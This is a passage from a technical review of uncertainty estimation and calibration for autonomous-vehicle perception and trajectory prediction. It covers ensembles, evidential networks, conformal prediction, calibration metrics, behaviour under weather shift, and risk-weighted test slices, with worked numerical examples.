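The total uncertainty in both rows is the entropy of 0.58, which is 0.98 bits. In the top row, each member's entropy is only 0.47 bits, because 0.9 and 0.1 are equally far from an even split, and the remaining 0.51 bits come from disagreement between members. Each member is fairly confident, but at least two favor the wrong class, which more training images might correct. In the bottom row, every member is uncertain about the image, so a better sensor is more likely to help than more training images. The car should probably slow down in either case.

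The members of an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, because they share training data and labels and can therefore make the same mistake. If all five members give a real pedestrian a probability of 0.01, the total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits.

Which part of the entropy the car uses also matters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) used an ensemble's total entropy to look for unknown objects, and many of the alarms fell on the boundaries between familiar things, where the aleatoric part is high.

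For positions, variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. The total variance is the average of the members' variances (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of their means (the epistemic part). If one member forecasts that a van will be 10 metres ahead and another forecasts 14 metres, each with a variance of 1 m², the aleatoric part is 1 m², the epistemic part is 4 m² and the total is 5 m².

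*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) used this split on drone recordings of German motorways. The model observes vehicles for three seconds and forecasts the next five. It predicts a distribution for acceleration and turning rate, draws samples, and calculates the path each sample produces. The ensemble reduced the average position error from 0.56 metres to 0.44, while Monte Carlo dropout only reduced it to 0.54.

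Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, also found that ensembles worked better than dropout, in a simulator where a small network steered a car along a track. They raised an alarm when uncertainty exceeded its usual level in sunny weather. On average over the three seconds before the car left the road, a five-member ensemble caught 94% of failures, and 78% of its alarms were correct. Dropout with 32 runs caught 92%, but only 37% of its alarms were correct. The ensemble was also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image against 13.6 for dropout. Each network took up less than 5 megabytes, so this speed is a poor guide to the computation needed to run five copies of a modern perception model.

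### Evidential networks

Evidential networks are an attempt to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single run. For each class c, the network outputs an amount of evidence e, which is zero or more. With C classes:

α_c = e_c + 1

S = Σ α_c

probability p_c = α_c / S

uncertainty u = C / S

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Suppose the classes are "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian". If the network outputs no evidence for either class, p is 0.5 and u is 1. If it outputs 49 units of evidence for each, p is still 0.5 but u is only 0.02. The first output would be appropriate for an object unlike any in the training data, and the second for a grainy image similar to ones in the training data.

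It is hard to train a network to behave this way. Training data contain few examples of unfamiliar inputs, so they do little to determine how much evidence the network should output for such inputs. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a 2022 result that models with different estimates of epistemic uncertainty can have identical training losses. The value of u may therefore partly reflect the developer's choice of settings.

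*Ev-YOLO* (Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues, 2026) obtained good results for box positions. It modifies YOLOv8, a fast object detector that divides the possible positions of each box edge into 16 bins, so that it outputs evidence for each bin. When a correct detection was compared with a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty 93% of the time, compared with 79% for the entropy of the standard detector. On recordings in bad weather, Ev-YOLO's figure rose to 95%, even though its accuracy score fell from 86 out of 100 to less than 7.

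Another comparison was much less favourable. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) adapted a large pretrained vision model to label every pixel of a street photograph as road, person, car and so on. The paper counted a pixel as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the median for the image, and measured what share of the wrongly labelled pixels were uncertain.

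| Method | Labelling accuracy (mean overlap with true regions) | Wrong pixels flagged as uncertain | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one run | 76.6% | 76.2% | 59 ms |
| Flipped and rescaled copies of the image | 76.8% | 81.3% | 203 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten runs | 76.1% | 80.2% | 656 ms |
| Ten output networks sharing one encoder | 74.4% | 91.7% | 315 ms |
| Evidential | 70.8% | 51.1% | 73 ms |

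A random score would flag about 50% of the wrong pixels, because half of all pixels lie above the median. The evidential network was therefore hardly better than chance, and it was also the least accurate. The conflict with the YOLOv8 results may come from the type of output, since Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues found their class uncertainty less robust than their box uncertainty.

The shared-encoder ensemble flagged the most errors, but even on a data-centre processor it took more than three times the 100 milliseconds available per frame at ten frames a second. Optimised software could reduce the running times of all the methods. The ensemble flagged 89% of wrong pixels in synthetic fog, compared with 80% for plain softmax entropy, but its advantage was smaller in synthetic rain, at 83% compared with 81%.

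### Distance and density scores

A more direct way to detect an unfamiliar input is to compare it with the training data. Raw pixels are a poor basis for this, because two pictures of one street can differ in every pixel. Engineers usually compare features, the numbers that the network computes for an object shortly before its final output. If the training features have mean m and covariance Σ, the Mahalanobis distance of a new feature list z is

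d(z) = √((z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m))

This is the distance from the mean, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction. Alternatively, one can fit a probability density q(z) to the training features and treat a low density as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) took the density approach in *Query2Uncertainty*. For each class, they fitted a density to the 256 features of each correctly detected training object, then used these densities to correct the detector's confidence and predicted variances. When they trained and adjusted a camera-based detector on Boston streets and tested it in Singapore, its confidence differed from its actual precision by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 5.1 for the same correction without the density. A simple density model took 0.6 milliseconds for 300 objects and a more elaborate one took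 9, so the method needs far less computation than an ensemble.

These scores capture only epistemic uncertainty. A blurred image of an ordinary pedestrian may lie close to the training data and still be ambiguous. A detector may also correctly recognise an unfamiliar object, such as a pedestrian in carnival costume. The scores are also unreliable at separating known objects from unknown ones. Kösel and colleagues compared lidar features with a language model's features for the names of the known classes. This reduced the share of unknown objects that passed as known, but only from 45% to 37% on one detector and from 46% to 39% on another.

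### Conformal prediction

None of these measures comes with a guarantee. A network may report a σ of 0.5 metres when its typical error is 1 metre, and developers have to check for this separately. Conformal prediction adds a margin to the output of any model, and under one condition the margin is guaranteed to contain the truth a chosen share of the time. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a forecast of where a pedestrian will be in one second:

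1. The developer sets aside n labelled encounters that played no part in training. Suppose n is 199.
2. For each encounter, the developer computes a score that is larger when the forecast is worse, such as the distance between the forecast and actual positions.
3. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the tolerated share of misses. (The brackets mean rounding up.) For 90% coverage, k = ⌈200 × 0.9⌉ = 180.
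4. The car draws a circle around each new forecast with the threshold as its radius. If the 180th smallest error was 1.2 metres, the radius is 1.2 metres.

If the new pedestrian and the 199 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change any probabilities, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The chance that it is among the lowest 180 is therefore 180/200, or 90%. This holds regardless of the model's quality, but a poor model produces a large circle. Some data that is convenient to collect does not meet the condition. For example, 199 consecutive frames of one pedestrian are not exchangeable with a frame of somebody else.

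The guarantee is an average over pedestrians and does not apply to each one. Suppose 90% of encounters happen in daylight, where the circle contains the pedestrian 95% of the time, and 10% happen at dusk, where it does so only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but the circle misses most pedestrians at dusk. Developers can calculate a separate threshold for each condition if they have enough calibration cases for each. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) reports coverage separately for lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving, which makes such differences visible.

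The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 199 cases, true coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and it is below 90% for nearly half of them. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) repeated the calibration 1,000 times on nuScenes, with 1,000 cases each time. Standard split conformal prediction averaged 90% coverage, but only stricter variants reached at least 90% for nine out of ten calibration sets.

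Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because a new case from different conditions is no longer equally likely to have any rank. The circle may then be too small or too large. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), regions designed for 90% coverage achieved 99.8% on nuScenes scenes with different speeds. Oversized regions can make a car brake for people who are nowhere near its path. Some online variants maintain average coverage over time by adjusting the threshold while the system runs, but they can correct it only after observing errors.

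High coverage requires a lot of data. The rank k cannot exceed n, so a miss rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases. To allow only one miss in 10,000, the developer needs at least 9,999 labelled encounters. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the largest error among them.

### Boxes, forecasts and driving plans

A detector outputs a class and a box for every object, and either may be wrong. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti et al., 2026) applies the conformal method to each of the four box edges. If each edge has 90% coverage, the guarantee for a whole box is only 60%, because the misses could all fall on different boxes. In the paper's tests, whole-box coverage was about 70% to 75%. Guaranteeing 90% for the box requires 97.5% for each edge. With 199 calibration cases, this moves the threshold from the 180th smallest score to the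 195th.

Ries and colleagues also divided each error by the predicted σ before calculating the threshold, then multiplied the resulting margin by σ for each new object. This makes the margins narrow for clearly visible objects and wide for half-hidden ones. On street scenes from the KITTI dataset, it raised the overlap between the enlarged boxes and the true ones from 75% to 80%. To classify an object, the method produces a set of possible classes, such as {pedestrian, cyclist}. With a target of 99%, the sets averaged 1.8 classes under the better of two scoring rules and 3.5 under the other.

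Ensembles and dropout are harder to use for boxes, because the software must first decide which boxes from different runs belong to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that this step often merged neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones standing close together. Using a six-member ensemble reduced the camera-based detector's accuracy from 38 to 33 on a 100-point scale and didn't improve the calibration of its confidence. Predicted variance worked much better for box positions, with an average gap between stated and actual coverage of 4 percentage points, compared with 29 for the ensemble and 36 for dropout. So although ensembles did well at labelling pixels and forecasting motorway traffic, they don't do well at every task.

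All of these box methods start from a detection. If the detector outputs no box for the woman between the vans, there is no σ and no margin to enlarge, so the methods don't measure the most serious kind of miss.

A prediction model must also account for several distinct futures. If the woman may either wait or step out, averaging the two outcomes puts her half a step off the kerb, where she is unlikely to be. Many prediction models therefore output several paths, each with a probability. The spread between these paths is mostly aleatoric, since even a perfectly trained model could not determine her intentions. This spread differs from disagreement between ensemble members, which might assign different probabilities to the same two paths.

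The choice of possible paths also limits what a model can forecast. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) groups recorded movements into patterns and keeps every forecast within the range spanned by the training paths. This helps prevent physically implausible forecasts, but it also stops the model from forecasting any movement outside that range, however many paths it outputs.

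A conformal region can consist of separate pieces, one around each possible path. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that a union of ellipsoids enclosed several possible vehicle movements much more tightly than a single ellipsoid while still meeting the coverage target, which leaves the planner more usable road. Chugh and Dorn calibrated each moment of the forecast separately and reached about 95% coverage with both the ensemble and dropout, and the ensemble's regions were about a fifth narrower. The planner needs coverage at every moment, because a collision could happen at any of them, but 95% coverage at each of five moments guarantees only 75% for all five together.

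An end-to-end planner may produce no objects or forecasts whose uncertainty can be calculated. One option is to give a shared network several output heads, as *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does for a policy that learns from rewards. Disagreement between the heads measures epistemic uncertainty, and the spread of the rewards they predict measures aleatoric uncertainty. Full ensembles of planners can also detect distribution shifts, but according to *Mimir* (2025), training several models greatly increases the cost of deployment. *SUPER-AD* (2025) keeps an intermediate bird's-eye-view map of the scene and calculates the uncertainty of each pixel, so that the planner can take unclear areas into account.

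Conformal prediction is harder to apply to a plan than to a forecast because the car cannot later observe what the correct plan was. A few seconds after forecasting a pedestrian's position, it can usually observe where she went and update the threshold. *ELLIPSE* (2026), which uses an evidential network to plan paths for robots, notes that the correct future path usually has to come from human annotators. The score then measures how far the plan departs from the path a person chose, and a plan can differ from a human driver's without being dangerous.

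### What each method requires from the developer

| Method | Uncertainty it mainly captures | Runs of the network per image | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Aleatoric | 1 | The output probabilities |
| Predicted variance | Aleatoric | 1 | Training of additional outputs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Epistemic | Often 10 or more | The network's internal layers, and sometimes retraining |
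| Deep ensemble | Both, if members output probabilities or variances | One for each member | Training data and the means to train several networks |
| Evidential network | Both, in principle | 1 | New outputs and retraining |
| Distance or density score | Epistemic | 1, plus the comparison | Internal features and training data |
| Altered copies of the input | A mixture | One for each copy | Control of the input, and the outputs |
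| Conformal prediction | Overall error, without separating its causes | 1 | The outputs and labelled calibration cases |

The access column matters most when a carmaker buys its perception software from a supplier, or when an outside assessor examines a finished system. The carmaker or assessor may be unable to retrain the network or read its features, but can still feed it flipped or slightly altured images and compare the outputs, or collect labelled encounters and use them to calculate conformal thresholds. Uncertainty wrappers, which estimate a model's error rate from conditions such as rain or darkness, also work without this access.

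If a supplier's detector outputs bounding boxes without variances, an assessor without access to its internals can calculate only fixed margins, which are too wide for clearly visible pedestrians and may be too narrow for half-hidden ones. A buyer can avoid much of this problem by requiring the supplier to provide a predicted variance and a distance score with every detection, since both add little to the running time.

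## Checking whether the calculated uncertainty is right

A confidence of 0.7 is useful to the planner only if about 70% of the detections with that confidence are correct. Engineers call this property calibration. A tester can't measure it from a single detection, which is either correct or incorrect. The tester needs many labelled examples that the developers didn't use to train the model or adjust its confidence. It is best to divide the data by drive, so that nearly identical frames don't end up in both the training and the test data.

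Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues include calibration among their test criteria in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report from a French research project on certifying automated transport. They also note that none of the performance requirements in the EU's 2022 regulation mentions AI components, so an assessor who wants evidence of calibration probably has to ask for it.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

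The tester sorts the detections into bins by confidence and works out what share of each bin is correct. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average confidence. Points on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated, and points below it are overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

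ECE = Σ (detections in bin / all detections) × |share correct − average confidence|

| Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | | | | 0.062 |

This detector's confidence is therefore 6.2 percentage points too high on average. The bottom bin has the largest gap but contributes less to this average than the middle bin because it has fewer detections.

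For positions, the tester checks intervals instead. Half of the true positions should fall inside the 50% intervals, 95% inside the 95% intervals, and so on. In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) ran an early check of this kind on a lidar detector for driving, found its uncertainty miscalibrated, and proposed three ways to correct it.

### Scoring rules, sharpness and risk-coverage curves

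A detector can have an ECE of zero and still not be useful. Suppose 700 of 1,000 candidate objects are real pedestrians. One detector gives every candidate a confidence of 0.70. Another gives 0.90 to 750 candidates, of which 675 are real, and 0.10 to the other 250, of which 25 are real. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the second helps the car tell pedestrians from other objects. The second detector is sharper, meaning that its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. For positions, a sharper model predicts narrower regions. Sharpness is calculated without labels, so a model can be sharp and wrong. It is only desirable in a model that is also calibrated.

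Proper scoring rules reward calibration and sharpness together. A rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. One example is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the object is real and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating confidence never improves the expected score. The two detectors above score 0.21 and 0.09. Another proper rule, the log score, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It penalizes confident errors heavily, giving 4.6 for a false detection reported at 0.99 and 1.2 for one at 0.70. The loss used to train a network to predict variances is the log score for a Gaussian, apart from a constant. Sicking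 and colleagues describe the log score as a hybrid measure of performance and uncertainty quality, so a better score may only mean that the model has become more accurate.

A risk-coverage curve shows whether the errors are concentrated among the least certain outputs. The tester plots the error rate among the most confident detections (the risk) against the share of all detections kept (the coverage). In the three-bin example, 7% of the 600 most confident detections are wrong, compared with 14.7% of the top 900 and 19.2% of all 1,000. The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged, even though this would make the ECE much worse.

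| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | At which confidence levels is the model over- or underconfident? |
| ECE | How large is the gap between confidence and accuracy on average? |
| Sharpness | How definite are the predictions, whether right or wrong? |
| Proper scoring rule | How good are the probabilities overall? |
| Risk-coverage curve | Do the errors fall where the model is least certain? |

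### When a detection counts as correct

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) adapts ECE to detectors by replacing accuracy with precision, the share of detections that match a real object. The resulting measure is called the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). A predicted box never fits the real object exactly, so the tester has to decide how close it must be to count as a match. The usual requirement is an overlap of at least 0.5, calculated as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The nuScenes benchmark instead requires their centres to be within 2 metres of each other.

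D-ECE treats a barely acceptable box and a perfect one alike. A localisation-aware version, LaECE, compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average quality of the box positions. The two measures can conflict. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) recalibrated a detector to minimise D-ECE. On a set of everyday photographs, D-ECE fell from 12.8 percentage points to 1.3, but LaECE rose from 13.2 to 15.7.

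The overlap rule penalizes the same position error more heavily when the object is small. If a box is 2 pixels too far to one side and 1 pixel too high, the overlap is 0.87 for a person measuring 32 by 96 pixels, but only 0.30 for one measuring 4 by 12. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studied people in infrared images taken from drones. Where no other person was nearby, a measure based on distance accepted 84% of the detections that the overlap rule had rejected. Distant pedestrians appear similarly small in images from a car's camera, so a tester who relies on overlap may conclude that the detector is overconfident about them when its boxes are only a few pixels off.

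The result also depends on the confidence cut-off below which the tester discards detections. Kuzucu and colleagues compared several calibration methods at different cut-offs. Cal-DETR was best at 0.30, the conventional choice, but simple temperature scaling clearly beat it at all the others. It makes sense to test at the cut-off the car will use.

### How an average hides distant pedestrians at night

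Suppose the detector reports distant pedestrians at night in 20 of the 600 detections in the top bin, but only 10 of them are real. Of the other 580 detections, 548 (94.5%) are correct, so a confidence of 0.95 is almost exactly right for them, but it is 45 percentage points too high for the 20 pedestrian detections. If 19 of those 20 had been real, as the confidence implies, the ECE would have been 0.053 instead of 0.062, a difference few people would notice.

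Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel. If detections with a confidence of 0.80 are correct 90% of the time in daylight and 70% of the time at dusk, a bin with equal numbers of each shows no gap.

Küppers and colleagues measured this effect on a detector called SSD. After ordinary recalibration, the error was about 1.3 percentage points when they sorted detections by confidence alone. When they also sorted by box width and height, the error was 10.7 points, barely below the 11.4 before recalibration. Recalibration that took box size into account reduced it to 4.7. On another detector, the error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb often first appears.

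Twenty detections are too few to measure the problem precisely. With 10 of 20 correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 27% to 73%. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side takes roughly 400 independent detections, and if the group makes up 2% of the data, the tester has to label 20,000 detections to get them. Small groups also produce gaps by chance. A perfectly calibrated detector with 20 detections at 0.80 confidence would show a gap of about 7 points on average. Küppers and colleagues ignored bins with fewer than eight detections, which makes the total more stable but excludes the rarest cases.

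### Recalibration and its limits

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. The developer divides the network's raw score z by a constant T, the temperature, before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5. The developer usually picks the value that gives the best log score on held-out data. For the three-bin example, that value is about 1.25. It changes the confidences from 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.91, 0.75 and 0.58, and reduces the ECE from 0.062 to 0.044.

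No temperature could fix the last bin, where only 40% of the detections are correct. Dividing z by T never changes its sign, so a confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the score, so it can move the confidence below 0.5. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any curve that never decreases. It would change the three confidences to exactly 0.93, 0.70 and 0.40. This gives an ECE of zero on the data used to fit the curve, so the tester has to measure the ECE again on fresh data.

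Kuzucu and colleagues compared the three methods on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, using a form of LaECE. The error was 20.3 points without recalibration, 20.9 with temperature scaling in its usual form, 9.6 with Platt scaling and 9.0 with isotonic regression. Fitting a separate temperature for each class and leaving out weak detections reduced the error of temperature scaling to 12.7, so much of its poor result came from how researchers normally apply it.

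All three methods assign the same new confidence to detections with the same class and original confidence, so they cannot lower the confidence of the 20 detections at night without also lowering that of the 580 others. Recalibration also keeps the confidences in the same order, apart from ties, so it does little to improve the risk-coverage curve. A separate correction for each kind of weather would help, but the car would then have to recognise the weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports that its camera-based weather estimators failed to isolate fog.

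### What changes with weather, city and sensor

Recalibration works best when the data used for fitting resemble what the car encounters. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to a different collection of photographs from the one they tested on, the D-ECE was 14.2 points, worse than the 12.8 without recalibration. It was 1.3 when they used data from the same collection as the test photographs.

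Beemelmanns and colleagues ran a larger test on nuScenes with a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one. They fitted each correction on 40% of the validation data and measured D-ECE on the rest. They then repeated the measurement on data with ten kinds of simulated corruption, such as snow and excessive brightness, at three levels of severity.

| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
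|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Platt scaling for each class | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Isotonic regression for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, adjusted for unfamiliar inputs | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The ranking of the recalibration methods is mostly the same on corrupted data, although isotonic regression and Platt scaling narrowly swap places on lidar. But the error with isotonic regression more than doubles for the camera and almost quadruples for lidar, so an error of 1.9 on ordinary data is a poor guide to the error in a snowstorm. Lidar's error is much larger than the camera's before recalibration but slightly smaller afterwards.

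Changing the city worsened calibration less than the corruptions did. In the Boston-to-Singapore test, the camera detector had a calibration error of 10.1 points. Isotonic regression roughly halved this error, while temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each class only reduced it to 8.5 points.

Rankings are less stable among methods that build calibration into training. In the tests by Kuzucu and colleagues, a method called TCD had a lower calibration error than Cal-DETR on clear Cityscapes images (16.8 against 21.3) but a higher one in synthetic fog (24.4 against 20.0). Isotonic regression had a lower error than both, at 9.0 on clear images and 10.0 in fog. The fog also raised a combined score for misses, false alarms and misplaced boxes from 57 to 70, so the detector became much worse at detecting objects while remaining almost as well calibrated.

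Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration on real bad-weather images either. *Semantic Prism* (2026) took models trained on Cityscapes and tested them on 406 street images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. DDPS-B0 labelled pixels more accurately than SegFormer-B0 (48.4% mean overlap against 46.5%) but was worse calibrated (12.1% ECE against 10.6%).

Much of the evidence relies on simulated weather because real examples are scarce. Taylor and colleagues note that one real fog dataset has only 101 images, and that DAWN, which covers fog, rain, snow and sand, has 1,027. Simulation lets a tester thicken the fog step by step and see where calibration fails; *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses three densities. But simulated fog is usually uniform, unlike a real bank of fog lit by oncoming headlights.

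### Confident errors, repeated frames and wrong labels

ECE barely reflects errors at the highest confidences. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 detections a confidence of 0.9999, which implies one error, but ten are wrong. Errors are ten times as frequent as implied, yet the gap between confidence and accuracy is only 0.0009. Nothing in these confidences would make a planner that relies on them cautious. Sicking and colleagues point to expected tail loss, which averages only the worst cases, as a better measure for safety. It still needs enough data to contain some of those cases.

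Video makes a dataset look larger than it is. If n detections come in groups of m frames, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group, the effective number of independent detections is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test set has 1,000 detections of 50 pedestrians, 20 frames each, and the correlation between frames of the same pedestrian is 0.9, the effective sample size is about 55. A tester who treats all 1,000 detections as independent will calculate a confidence interval about four times too narrow. Resampling whole encounters instead of individual frames gives a more realistic interval.

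Wrong labels can make a well-calibrated detector look overconfident. Suppose 95 of 100 detections with a confidence of 0.95 are real pedestrians, but the annotators missed 10 of the 95 because parked cars partly hid them. The measured precision is then 0.85. A developer who recalibrates to match it will lower the detector's confidence, most likely for partly hidden pedestrians if the correction takes visibility into account. If the annotators also missed such pedestrians in the training data, the detector may instead learn to ignore them, and the calibration check will not reveal the problem. Relabelling a sample of the apparent false alarms and some frames with no detections would expose both problems.

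### Objects that never receive a score

D-ECE covers only the boxes a detector outputs. If the detector finds 700 of 1,000 pedestrians and its confidence in those 700 is accurate, the D-ECE can be zero despite 300 misses. Raising the confidence cut-off may improve the D-ECE by removing doubtful boxes around real people. Küppers and colleagues conclude that nobody can calibrate a black-box detector for missed objects. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) therefore recommends measures that also include the candidates a detector classifies as background, but this requires access to those candidates.

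Missed objects are often the main problem when conditions change. *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (Oksuz, 2023) argues for testing accuracy, calibration and behaviour under shift together. According to Taylor and colleagues, one detector in that paper, trained on one driving dataset and tested on another, missed 58% of the objects, while only 13% of its detections were false. The paper also calls for an uncertainty estimate for the whole image, which could warn that the detector is unreliable in a scene even if it outputs no boxes.

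Taylor and colleagues tried to control misses directly by using conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction, to set the confidence cut-off. They looked for the highest cut-off at which a detector would miss no more than 20% of the objects in an image on average. A cut-off chosen on clear days produced miss rates of 28% to 36% at night. Separate cut-offs for night brought the rate back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a car to brake for. On DAWN, a single cut-off for all weather led to a miss rate of 25% in fog, whereas separate ones kept misses to about 19% with at most 6.2 false alarms per image. Even 20% is a loose limit for a safety function, although it applies to single frames and not to whole encounters.

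The tester therefore has to report missed detections as well as calibration, preferably for each kind of encounter. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) proposes measuring the farthest distance at which a system reliably detects an object, which is easy to relate to braking. In tests on a closed road in Virginia, in clear and rainy weather and under three kinds of lighting, this measure showed differences that conventional measures did not.

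### Choosing data slices by risk

A slice is a subset of the test data with something in common, such as darkness or a certain distance. Measuring each slice separately can reveal differences that the average hides, and these are sometimes unexpected. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a model adapted to clear weather scored 75.1% overall for labelling pixels, but only 57.8% at night. It scored 83.5% in fog, higher than its 78.6% in clear weather.

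Since nobody can label enough data for every possible slice, Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes choosing them by risk. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, and the protocol works as follows:

1. Engineers list hazardous conditions. A language model can suggest candidates, which the engineers then review.
2. They define each slice by a rule that software can apply, such as low average brightness for night or a person's box close to a vehicle's box for occlusion.
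3. Each slice gets a weight, which rises with the severity of a miss, the exposure to the condition and the danger of overreliance, and falls if the hazard is easy to detect.
4. Each frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices, plus an optional term for uncertainty or poor image quality. The testers examine the frames with the highest scores.
5. The report gives the results together with a statement of which slices had too little data.

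Hüger tried this on 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, with a small pedestrian detector and a budget of 200 frames. Occlusion had a weight of 0.23, night 0.19 and small or distant pedestrians 0.15. Frames that showed a missed pedestrian and belonged to at least one risk slice made up 34.0% of a random sample, 35.0% of a sample chosen by simple rules and 98.5% of the frames with the highest risk scores.

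Most of the increase from 34.0% to 98.5% came from excluding frames that belonged to no risk slice. There were 634 such frames out of 1,000, so a random sample could be expected to score only about 37% even if every frame in a slice contained a miss. The random sample's score of 34.0% implies that roughly 93% of the frames in slices did. Picking frames at random from within the slices would therefore have worked nearly as well as ranking them. The detector was also very weak, missing 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians in the random sample. A stronger detector would make fewer errors, and ranking could then make more of a difference.

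The rules for occlusion and small pedestrians also depended on the detector's own output. If the detector missed everyone in a frame, neither rule could apply. This may explain why it missed a smaller share of the pedestrians in the high-risk frames (87.3%) than in the random ones. Hüger acknowledges that the rules and the detector can fail together. Labels, lidar or a second detector would be a safer basis for choosing slices.

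Selecting frames by risk is still worthwhile, because testers can check only a limited number of frames, and most frames in a random sample are easy. In Hüger's experiment, it raised the share of frames with suspected occlusion from 15% to 61%. But error rates on the selected frames do not represent ordinary driving, so the tester also needs a random sample or has to weight each slice by how often it occurs in the ODD. Engineers can also choose the wrong risk weights. Hüger gave glare and blur lower weights partly because they were less frequent in the available frames, which could leave conditions that are scarce in the data undertested.

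RISC can test calibration as well as misses if testers draw a reliability diagram for each slice, but each slice then needs a few hundred independent detections. Only two of Hüger's 1,000 frames were recorded at night. The protocol selected both and flagged the evidence for night as weak. Hüger suggests adding quotas for each slice, but testers would first have to record more driving after dark to fill the quota for night.

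## From a model's uncertainty to the risk of a driving situation

A detector may give the same score of 0.5 to a shape behind a fence and a shape at the kerb. The uncertainty hardly matters for the shape behind the fence, because the car would drive the same way whether or not it is a person, but an error about the shape at the kerb could make the car hit someone instead of braking. To estimate risk from uncertainty, engineers have to work out whether an error would change the car's manoeuvre and how much harm would follow.

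Many errors are harmless. If the software mistakes a cyclist 60 metres ahead for a pedestrian, the car may slow down in the same way as it would for a cyclist. The car will almost certainly hit a plastic bag lying in its lane, but this does no damage, while braking hard for the bag could cause a rear-end crash. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction for a component that recognises stop signs in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. They count an error as a safety violation only if the component reports no stop sign when there is one and gives no warning that it may be wrong.

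### From an uncertain position to a probability of collision

Suppose the car is travelling at 36 km/h and will pass the woman between the vans in two seconds. The detector's score is 0.7, and calibration checks have confirmed that 70% of detections with that score are real. The car will sweep a strip of road 2.4 metres wide, which includes some allowance for the width of her body. The prediction model gives an 80% chance that she waits one metre outside the strip and a 20% chance that she steps into the middle of it.

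Her position is uncertain in both cases. The measured position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres across the road, and the forecast adds 0.4 metres if she waits and 0.95 metres if she steps out. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up, so the combined standard deviations are √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres and √(0.3² + 0.95²) = 1.0 metres. With Gaussian errors, the results are:

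| | She waits | She steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 80% | 20% |
| Expected position | 1.0 m outside the strip | Middle of the strip |
| Combined standard deviation | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
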